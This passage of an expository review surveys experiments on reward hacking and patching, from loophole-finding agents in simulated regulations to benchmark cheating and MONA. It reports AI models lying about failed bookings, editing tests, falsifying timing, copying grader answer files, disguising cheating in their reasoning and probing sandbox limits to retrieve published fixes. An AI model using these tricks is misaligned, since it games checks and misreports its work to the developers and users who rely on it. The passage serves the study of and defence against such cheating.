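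### A hockey game with forbidden shots

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an Electronic Arts ice hockey game. They trained an agent to score goals, then recorded its usual type of shot and the spot it shot from. The next agent earned nothing for that type of shot within two metres of that spot. They repeated this for 30 rounds, adding a ban whenever an agent found a good enough strategy. Without bans, 20 separately trained agents had found only two strategies between them.

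All of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, but only three of the last eleven did. Some of the strategies were nearly equivalent. Two agents, for example, shot from almost the same spot but used different types of shot. Other agents learned to score without shooting, which the researchers hadn't expected, so their software had no way to record it.

How similar two plans are depends on what you compare. In another pair, the agents shot from nearly the same place but skated there from opposite sides, so a player might well call them different plans. A ban can also miss part of the plan it is meant to block. One agent shot from two places, and the researchers centred the ban on its average position. About a third of its shots fell outside the circle, and later agents could still earn reward for shots like those.

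The falling yield suggests that bans can remove all the good strategies in a small domain. But each round trained a new agent from scratch, so the experiment shows which strategies were left, not how one system adapts to a ban.

### Simulated regulations that gain a patch for every loophole

SocioHack, the test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, comes closer to the situation Arbital imagined, because one model keeps learning as patches accumulate, and both the rules and the patches are in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated environments. For 32, they took real regulations in which people had found loopholes, removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes, and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes. The last 20 move the invented regulations to settings such as a magical academy, so that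 the model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

In each round, a language model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, and writes six strategies for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model matches each strategy to a fixed list of actions, works out their effects from rules hidden from the first model, and calculates the score. A strategy that breaks a patch gets no reward. The others get more reward the higher they rank among the six, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then reinforces the strategies with the most reward. The second model also turns every successful loophole into a written patch for the next round.

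In one environment, a traveller earns points for saving money on flights. The model's strategy included buying a cheap ticket to a more distant city and getting off at a stopover, the traveller's real destination. The model advised keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings and travelling with only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final city.

After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the loopholes listed in the answer key the model had found. They compared this count with those of two untrained copies, one that wrote the same number of strategies in one pass and another that saw the patches as they accumulated.

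| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no patches or training | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Patches without training | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Patches with training | 61% | 52% | 52% |

On real regulations, training with patches found 61% of the loopholes, against 54% for a single pass, so most of that ability was present before training began. The untrained model found fewer real loopholes with patches than without them. In the fictional worlds, a single pass did best. Liu and colleagues point out that the invented rules concentrate their weaknesses around planted loopholes, so less is left to find after the first success, whereas real regulations have several interacting weaknesses.

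These comparisons don't isolate the effect of patching on a model that is learning. To do that, the researchers would also have needed to train a model without patches and see whether it found fewer loopholes or kept using the same one.

### What happened over a hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real regulations. The rounds in this table start at zero.

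| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Patches by the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Loopholes kept accumulating throughout the runs, but in most environments the highest scores came early. Later loopholes were usually worth less, and in four of the five environments no strategy passed in the final round. This suggests that the patches were making loopholes harder to find and less valuable, but one round is too small a sample to show that the model had run out of them.

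Some of the later strategies were nearly the same as earlier ones. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the model kept the same exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. According to Liu and colleagues, this happened because many patches prohibited the visible signs of a loophole but didn't block its mechanism. They don't report what share of the later strategies were near-equivalents.

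The drug-patent run also turned up exploits that were less alike. An early patch stopped brand-name drug makers from getting repeated 30-month delays to a competitor's approval. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, and then the extra years of protection that companies can get by slightly changing a drug. These loopholes all keep cheaper drugs from patients, but companies use different legal tools to exploit them, so a patch that fully closed one would not have closed the others.

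### Heavier penalties and less random sampling

Making the penalties heavier did little to prevent any of this. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 20, so in a social media environment, for instance, the penalty for having an account suspended rose from 100 points to 2,000. Across the real regulations, heavier penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole but hardly changed the share it eventually found. This is probably because the penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as getting suspended, which a good loophole avoids.

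Liu and colleagues also tried making the search less varied. They lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, in three environments about insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. At the lowest temperature, the share of known loopholes the model found fell from 0.70 to 0.57. The scores are multiples of a tenth, so if each environment had ten known loopholes, this was a drop from 21 to 17 out of 30. A difference that small could be partly chance. Raising the temperature above the normal setting increased the share to 0.80. With a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, the share was between 0.67 and 0.73 at every strength they tried.

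### How far to trust a simulated society

One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the societies, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole. People checked a sample of 100 of these judgements and agreed with 93. In a separate check, they accepted about 90% of the model's interpretations of which actions a strategy involved. These checks give some confidence in the scoring, but they can't show whether a real airline or tax office would respond as the simulated one did.

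The counts of rediscovered loopholes also need caution because the real loopholes were already public, so the model may have remembered some of them from its training data. A broad strategy can also match many amendments at once, and the judge matched the airline strategy to nine out of ten. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the mechanism exists and do not estimate economic damage.

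Many of the patches in SocioHack did not address the mechanism of the loophole they were meant to close. SocioHack therefore shows that a long series of poor patches can fail, but not that good patches would.

### A filter that replaced lies with discouragement

An earlier experiment, with only one patch, produced a clearer near-equivalent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked it to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

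The researchers then had a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the first model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Like the lie, this let the model avoid admitting that the tool had failed, and it was harder for the filter to recognise.

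Even without the filter, some of the model's replies had cast doubt on the trip. Once the filter removed the lies, these subtler replies were among the well-rated examples that remained, so training strengthened them without the model needing to work out how to evade the filter.

The filter often reduced harmful behaviour in the other scenarios, which included advice on drugs and conversations about politics, though no version of it worked best in all of them. Williams and colleagues also mixed in standard safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the model's scores on general safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour. The users were simulated, and the main model was small even for 2024. The experiment shows how filtering can produce a subtler near-equivalent of the behaviour it targets, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens in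 current systems.

### Repairing the tests that grade AI agents

Developers measure AI agents with benchmarks, sets of tasks that a program usually scores. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to cheat on 1,968 such tasks and confirmed that at least one model could cheat on each of 323 tasks.

One task could be vulnerable in several unrelated ways. In one case, an agent had to install a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replaced the program that reports screen sizes with one that printed the three expected answers. Checking that the reporting program was genuine would stop only the last trick.

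Sometimes it is hard to say whether two exploits are near-equivalents. On the KernelBench benchmark, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the score is

speed-up = time taken by a reference program / time taken by the agent's program.

An agent can cheat on a speed benchmark by changing the clock so that its own program seems to take no time. In one run, an agent instead made the reference program do useless work before each test, and the benchmark recorded a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Both tricks falsify the ratio of the reference program's running time to that of the agent's program, but a patch that protected only the clock would not prevent the second.

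Zhong and colleagues automated the patching with three AI agents. The first looked for a way to cheat, the second patched the scoring program, and the third checked that an honest solution could still pass. The agents repeated this up to ten times per task, and the researchers then tested the patched programs against a stronger model. On KernelBench, the rate at which that model cheated successfully fell from 76% to zero. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents work through a command line, it fell only from 39% to 17%.

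The KernelBench tasks all use the same scoring program, so a patch written for one can protect the rest. The Terminal Bench tasks are much more varied, and some can't be repaired by changing the scoring program. For instance, one task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

The patches also caused more honest attempts to fail. On Terminal Bench, the share that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the third agent with a single reference solution to save time. The final patches accepted that solution but rejected every honest program that the stronger models wrote. After the researchers had the patching agent relax two restrictions, 98% of the Gemini model's honest programs passed, the same share as before the patches, and cheating still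 failed. A low rate of cheating may therefore just mean that the scorer has become too strict.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) patched ten benchmarks once, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when their automated attacker tried again, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. Those four had better basic designs, and repeated patching brought the share below 10% on each within three rounds, and to zero on two.

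The others had deeper flaws, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same place, which gave the agent many ways to tamper with its score. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design that blocks this access. They do not classify the new exploits by similarity, but some were probably near-equivalents because they relied on the same flaw.

A new exploit may gain little over an honest answer, even if one follows almost every patch. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that patches rubrics, the lists of criteria a language model uses to grade answers. After the first patch, an attacking model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). But over repeated patches, the exploits' average lead over honest answers fell from 0.43 to 0.01, on a scale that compares their grades. Someone who checked only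 whether an exploit existed would conclude that the first patch usually failed, and would miss that repeated patching removed nearly all of the advantage of cheating.

The attackers in these benchmark experiments were told to cheat, unlike the model in SocioHack, so the results are better evidence of which exploits remain than of what an ordinary agent would do.

### Telling a model not to cheat

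The simplest patch is an instruction. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried several on a task where a model cheated in 80% of attempts. According to figures reproduced by Rogero, the model still cheated in 80% of attempts when told "Please do not cheat", 70% when told "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. All these figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per instruction. If there were so few, the differences may be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

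Newer models seem to respond better to instructions not to cheat. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models word games and puzzles together with a file system that contained a hidden solution and a flaw in the game's code. All five cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly told not to hack, but some cheating remained. The models played only ten games for each combination of puzzle and instruction type. In a separate test, they cheated more on harder versions of the games, so a model that obeys an instruction on an easy task may not obey it on a hard one.

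Training can also work against an instruction. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, described three ways of fooling a programming test to four open models, then trained the models with rewards for passing it. Instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating. One model could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

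In these cases, the models often did exactly what they had been told not to do, so they didn't need to find a similar plan that was still allowed. An instruction leaves the forbidden plan available, so it works as a patch only if the model gives the instruction enough weight.

Telling a model not to cheat may work better if it can also report a faulty test, because reporting is a better alternative to cheating than giving up. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models. When a short instruction told them not to cheat and to leave a task unfinished if they couldn't do it honestly, six still cheated at least sometimes. When they had a formal policy and a way to report the problem, six didn't cheat at all, and the remaining cases were concentrated in two Gemini models.

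## Experiments that restrict options or weaken the search

A model that ignores an instruction not to cheat still can't copy test answers that aren't on the computer. Since 2025, several researchers have removed options in this way and measured both the cheating and any loss of useful work. There is less evidence about weakening the search.

### Moving the answers out of reach

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step jobs such as tracing a fault through a server's logs or speeding up a slow program. The models could do the jobs honestly, but they could also take shortcuts. Thaman did not plant these shortcuts. They existed because the workspace was set up in the common way, with scoring scripts and background files in the same place as the task. A program outside the workspace checked the results, and a set of rules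 searched the record of each run for signs of cheating, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest.

OpenAI's o3 had to pick certain entries out of a 50-megabyte log, a task that takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 looked through the folders, found a file meant only for the grading program, and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman blocked o3's access to that file, o3 did the task properly.

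The hardened environment gave models access to fewer files, protected the scoring process, checked that they had completed each step, and randomised intermediate results. Together, these measures cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring process alone reduced exploits by about 42%, and restricting files alone reduced them by about 37%.

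Part of this improvement follows from how Thaman counted cheating. The rules treated any reading of the grader's files as cheating, and models couldn't read those files once they were gone. Preventing this is the purpose of the restriction, but the rules might miss an unfamiliar trick that models used instead. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no cheating, but that result is compatible with a true rate of missed cheating of nearly 6%, about as large as the whole improvement.

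Thaman also made the jobs harder without adding any shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard jobs cheated on 1.2% and 1.8% of the harder ones. Those two increases could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models probably isn't. Roth and colleagues saw the same pattern in their word games and puzzles.

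In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared restrictions with instructions. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, if the right answer was 2, a test might accept only 3. No program that followed the description could pass, so a pass meant the model had cheated.

The models found four ways to do it. Some edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. Some wrote code whose output counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, code that gave a different answer the second time the test called it, or code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 used all four methods.

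Hiding the tests, which removes information that nearly all the cheating methods require, brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their ordinary performance. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it left the other three methods available.

Zhong and colleagues gave the models stricter instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. In a separate trial, they also let models hand a faulty task to a person and stop there. GPT-5's cheating rate changed as follows.

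| Change | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Self-contained programming problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs to real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Repairs to real software projects | 54% | 9% |

Wording that almost eliminated cheating on short problems reduced it much less on large ones. The option to hand over the task reduced cheating far more, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It also cut o3's cheating from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Like the reporting channel in the earlier test of eight models, this option widened the set of permitted plans.

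Hiding tests also can't make up for gaps in what they cover. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid up to 30% of the tests for each of 154 programming problems. In three cases, Anthropic's coding agent passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a program that didn't solve the general problem, because the tests covered too few kinds of input to reveal the failure.

### Rewarding one step at a time

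To take away a file or hide a test, designers must know what a system might misuse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted a restriction that would work even when the overseer could not recognise a harmful plan. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), developed at Google DeepMind, changes which plans training reinforces without making any of them impossible.

Suppose the family's robot drags a cushion in front of the camera and leaves the toys where they are. Moving the cushion earns nothing at the time, but on the next step the camera sees a clear floor and the robot gets 10 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier step credit for the later reward, so the robot learns to begin by moving the cushion. At step i, it aims to maximise the expected value of

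rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ determines how much later rewards count.

MONA instead maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be for what comes later. The overseer must give it without seeing how the plan turns out. If the family see no point in moving the cushion, they give that step 0, and the 10 points that follow won't change this. If they give 3 for bringing the toy box closer, the robot learns to do that. They don't have to realise that the cushion would fool the camera. It is enough that they can't see how it would help.

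Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each environment, both methods used the same rewards, so the comparison shows the effect of letting later rewards influence earlier steps.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. In one case, it repeatedly checked what should happen to an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which they acknowledge may have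 affected how it learned.

The next environment involved imaginary loan applications. The model summarised an application and then, seeing only the summary, decided whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and one that used it could average 1.

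Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone. The model described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor did not detect this. To confirm that nationality was affecting the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, and the ordinarily trained model did much worse. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

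The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, and the game lasts only 50. Agents that could plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

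Because this environment is simple, Farquhar and colleagues could train agents to plan anywhere from one to 50 steps ahead. Agents blocked the camera more often as this horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating. In a real task, designers would have to choose the horizon without knowing how many steps the shortest harmful plan would take.

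MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested five ways of producing approval. When approval came from another model trained to supply it, the agents did not fully learn the task with limited training. It is unclear whether more training would restore useful performance or bring back the cheating.

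MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, a model could look at its tests and write a program that just lists the expected answers. An agent might also take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happened to look useful. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such a plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

MONA also keeps a system from learning good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using MONA on current systems, whose mistakes people can usually detect and correct, and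 propose it for future systems that people can't supervise as well.

### Selecting less hard

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the best-known experiment on weaker selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its scores. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the chosen answer's proxy score kept rising, but its score from the large model rose and then fell.

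The large model's score, treated here as the true score, followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones. α and β depend on the proxy. When the best of n answers is chosen, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
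|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six. Stopping at 148 would give the best result, but a designer would need the true score to find that point, and they were using the proxy to avoid measuring it. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It did not measurably improve the true score a model could reach at a given distance from the original, and it worked much like stopping the training early.

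Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), found the same rise and fall and developed a method for choosing how hard to select. The method improved the trade-off on mathematics, reasoning and human-preference tasks, but tuning it requires some answers whose true scores are known.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025) proposes a penalty based on how often the trained and trusted policies end up in each situation and what they do there. The usual KL penalty compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. The new penalty responds more strongly when something rare becomes common, and it worked better than the usual one in four settings, including training from human feedback. This result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a model made very rare answers a billion times as likely while its KL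 divergence barely changed.

Designers can also weaken a search by allowing fewer attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated on 38% of impossible repairs when they could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, and on 33% when they had one submission. Having one submission also reduced their success on ordinary repairs from 83% to 80%. The effect on cheating was modest, as it was in SocioHack when researchers made word choice less random.

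Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied cheating in small grid games they had converted to text. Each game keeps a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one game, an agent should complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. After reinforcement learning, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points but had a hidden score near zero. Completing laps could have earned them about 50 points.

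Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, though not all of them in every game:

- **Larger models**, with up to 14 billion parameters, still went back and forth over the arrow.
- **Finer credit for individual steps** made no difference.
- **Prompts that encouraged exploration** delayed the cheating in a game with a forbidden shortcut, but the models returned to the shortcut once they had found it.
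- **A longer memory**, of ten steps instead of two, did not help in that game either.
- **A reward for more varied word choices** had almost no effect when it was small and made the models incoherent when it was ten times larger.

These failures aren't evidence against weaker optimisation, because most of the remedies were meant to help the models explore more widely or learn more precisely. Every run had a small KL penalty, which didn't prevent the cheating. Çağatan and Zhao never varied the penalty, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have worked. The models found the back-and-forth trick almost immediately, and weaker optimisation does little to prevent tricks that are easy to find, such as hiding toys under the sofa.

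Farquhar and colleagues add that designers who can't detect the cheating have no good way to decide how strong a penalty should be, and that a quantilizer's cut-off is also hard to choose. They argue for both points but don't test either.

Restricting options has worked better so far than weakening the search. In *ImpossibleBench*, the closest thing to a direct comparison, hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating on software repairs, while allowing only one submission reduced it by five percentage points. Both changes lowered ordinary performance somewhat, though Thaman found that restrictions can sometimes have almost no effect on it. But these restrictions worked on computers where designers could identify the scoring scripts and answers and put them out of reach. This is harder in the family's home, where they can move the camera's plug away from the robot but can't remove every place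 where a toy might be out of sight.

### Models that keep looking

Some models keep trying to cheat even when every route is closed. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 software projects, such as writing a C compiler or building a copy of the messaging service Slack, that they thought would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and gave each combination five attempts at every project, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

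Before including a project, Desai and colleagues had an AI agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they fixed any weaknesses it found. During the runs, other safeguards blocked forbidden shortcuts or monitored for them. On some projects, another agent tried the finished product, since it is hard to tell from ordinary tests whether a website works well for its users.

Afterwards, the researchers used a language model to examine every run. The agent took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of runs and submitted work with a deliberate bypass in 10.2% (132 runs). None of those runs earned a reward. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

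The defences' perfect record is partly due to how Desai and colleagues found the bypasses. One sign of a bypass was an alarm in the scoring program, and any bypass that set it off had already failed. A bypass that left no trace could have earned a reward without being counted, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. Even if the 132 bypasses were a fair sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

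The attempts also wasted work, because even if a restriction keeps a false result from earning a reward, the agent has still spent hours producing it. In a closer study of 526 failed runs, Desai and colleagues attributed 81, or 15%, to reward hacking.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment with no existing solutions to find. The 20 tasks were problems that the maintainers of three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, had already solved. Gui removed the later versions of the code, blocked the network, and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models from Chinese developers and a Claude model for comparison each attempted every task three times.

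Models usually began by attempting the task legitimately and looked for the existing solution when they got stuck. Gui divided these attempts to find it into three tiers. In the mildest, a model looked for later versions of the code in the project's history or online. In the next, it searched the version-control system's internal storage for records that ordinary users never see. In the most serious, it left the project and searched the rest of the disk, or tested the limits of the closed environment.

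All of these attempts failed. In one, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was taking a benchmark and reasoned that the official solution might still be somewhere on the machine. It went through all three tiers, found nothing, and settled on its own plan. In another, a model from the GLM family remembered that an official solution existed and tried to download it. When it couldn't, it worked out the answer by analysing the code.

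Nearly all the models made such attempts, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception: Gui's rules flagged it on only one task, a software build problem where looking at the installed packages was probably ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' flagged actions may have been equally innocent. Gui also chose tasks likely to provoke cheating, and reported which kinds of attempt occurred on each task but not how many runs contained them. The study therefore shows that the attempts recur, but not how often they would occur in normal work.

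Gui thinks the models learned to look for answers during training, in environments that accidentally contained them. That would explain why they kept looking when there was nothing to find. Gui did not train any models, so the explanation is untested. Other audits that Gui cites found that blocking the network did not stop models from trying to cheat, while instructions that named the forbidden routes reduced the attempts.

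Restricting a trained model doesn't change what it learned, so it may exploit the next gap left open, and boundaries have failed in other tests. Changing what training rewards can remove the unwanted behavior, at least in a simple case. Farquhar and colleagues took a Camera Dropbox agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The agent learned to push in a single box without blocking the camera, although it was still able to block it.

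## What developers have seen in training and testing

Companies that train coding agents routinely patch exploits, and several have published accounts of the results. Most of these accounts come from engineers trying to fix a problem, not from planned experiments.

### Closing leaks in coding tasks

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an open model for coding agents. The model practised on real projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task started with a project as it was before somebody fixed a particular fault. The model had to fix the fault itself, and it earned its main reward if the result passed the project's tests.

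The original fix was already public, and a project's stored history sometimes contained a copy. Other developers had reported this leak, so the team removed the parts of the history that might hold later versions. Later in training, the agents found many new ways to reach the same answers, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading its history again. The team thought it unreasonable to cut off the network completely, because agents need it to set up their tools, read documentation and install software.

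Instead, they blocked every command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading records of the agent's runs, they concluded that this had "effectively eliminated" the cheating.

Both sides can cite this case. The agents' later methods were near-equivalents of the first, since all of them retrieved the published fix. They also appeared as the agents became more capable, as Arbital predicts. But the second patch covered a whole class of commands, and the agents apparently found no way around it. The team also trained agents without that patch, and those agents learned to retrieve fixes with a variety of commands. With the patch, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team took as a sign that the agents were learning to work through long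 problems. However, the team did not say how many runs they read, and a reader looking for known tricks can easily miss a new one.

Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a similar case at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and reached about 64%. That score would have put it first on the public leaderboard, but it had not improved nearly as much on other benchmarks. The model had been copying fixes from the projects' histories. The team removed the later history, which contained the fixes, and then found agents looking for them on GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked well on this family of benchmarks, though it interfered with legitimate uses. Some agents still searched web archives and the public registries from which programmers download software.

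Adams and colleagues describe the tricks as layers that they uncovered by reading more runs, so the agents may have been using some of the later tricks before the first patch. The sequence may therefore partly reflect the order in which the researchers found the tricks, though it looks like a search that moves to the nearest open route each time somebody closes one.

They concluded that patching benchmarks could not remove the deepest layers, because an agent with network access can always find a published solution somewhere. Some searches are also hard to classify. One agent found a program online that had inspired its task but was not a copy of the answer. Good programmers look for similar solved problems, so banning such searches would also forbid useful work.

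### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team returned to the problem in June 2026 with *The Verification Horizon*. By then they had also cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They still found such fixes to the environment insufficient on their own, because as agents improve, they may discover shortcuts that people have trouble anticipating.

The evidence comes from another model, Qwen-Turbo, which passed the tests in 60% of its training runs. It searched the project's history in 21% of runs, and 57% of those passed. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those passed. So the model kept searching the history after this had stopped helping, while retrieving a solution, which the team had not blocked, was associated with success. This is only a correlation, and Thaman found that models tend to cheat more on harder tasks, so we can't tell how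 many of these runs would have passed without the shortcut.

The team then added a monitor to training that checked each run's commands, network connections and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalised the model for any match. After each stage, an AI reviewer looked through recent runs for new tricks, and the team added those that recurred to the list. They compared the resulting model with one trained without the monitor, using three software-repair benchmarks.

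| Average result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell with the monitor, but the share of runs that passed without a flagged shortcut rose by half. Without the monitor, that share dropped sharply late in training while the total stayed high, so a developer who watched only the total would have preferred the worse model.

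This comparison is stronger evidence than the team's earlier report, but it relied on the monitor to identify cheating. Training had penalised whatever the monitor flagged, so a model that had learned to cheat undetected would appear in the first row of the table. Updating the list makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, and cites Skalse and colleagues in support. But their theorem concerns whether a hack exists, not whether training will find it. The monitor's results suggest that people can keep cheating rare for some time if they add patches as fast as new tricks appear.

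A better proxy can sometimes remove the need for patches. The Qwen team also trained models to build web pages, and at first scored the pages from their code and screenshots. The models learned to write increasingly long code to raise their scores. Longer code stopped raising scores when a new judge operated each page in a browser and scored what happened, because extra code doesn't by itself make a button work.

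### Allowing only listed connections

Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, then deleted the projects' histories and blocked all network connections except those to a whitelist of software registries. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

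If the audit was right, about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 percentage points came from retrieved fixes, yet closing the main routes lowered its score by only 14 points. If the stricter environment stopped the cheating, the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems itself but had looked up the answers anyway, and the restriction reduces performance less than the audit alone would suggest. Some cheating may have continued, though, because the whitelist allowed software registries, where some of Poolside's agents had looked for answers, and Jain calls the network control a best effort.

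### Whether more capable models cheat more

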